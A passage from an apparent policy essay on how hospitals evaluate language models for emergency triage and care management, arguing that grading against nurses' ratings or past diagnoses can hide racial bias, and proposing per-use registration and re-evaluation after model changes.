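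If a hospital tests a language model for emergency triage by how often it agrees with nurses' ratings on the Emergency Severity Index, those ratings become the label. A model that agreed every time would reproduce the index's worse performance for Black patients. To detect that disparity, the hospital would need a separate standard, such as the list of dangerous conditions that doctors and nurses drew up for the Playbook's test.

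*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) instead looks for bias in how a model responds to 32 details about patients, such as their type of insurance and how they arrived, that should not directly affect the urgency level it assigns. This check is useful, but a model could ignore all 32 details and still be unfair if the urgency levels themselves were worse at identifying critical illness in one group.

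Diagnoses can cause the same problem in heart disease. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses may reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources. A hospital that graded a language model against past diagnoses would mark it wrong for spotting an illness doctors had missed.

The commitment should therefore be made for each use and its evaluation. The hospital, or the company that built the product around the model, would register the task, the instructions given to the model, the model version, the standard for a good answer and the second health measure. The nurse's examination would work unchanged, because it needs only the patients' ranking. This matters if a hospital asks a language model to choose people for care management from their records. Patients who see doctors more often tend to have longer records,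 and the model could mistake a long record for greater need even though nobody trained it on cost.

Language models also change often. A new version or a rewritten instruction can alter the ranking even when the stated target stays the same, so the hospital should log each change as an amendment and rerun the evaluation on stored cases. Registering every question a doctor types into a chatbot would be impractical. Hospitals could be required to register only repeated uses that rank patients or decide who gets care, but registration would then miss bias in the advice doctors seek about individual patients.
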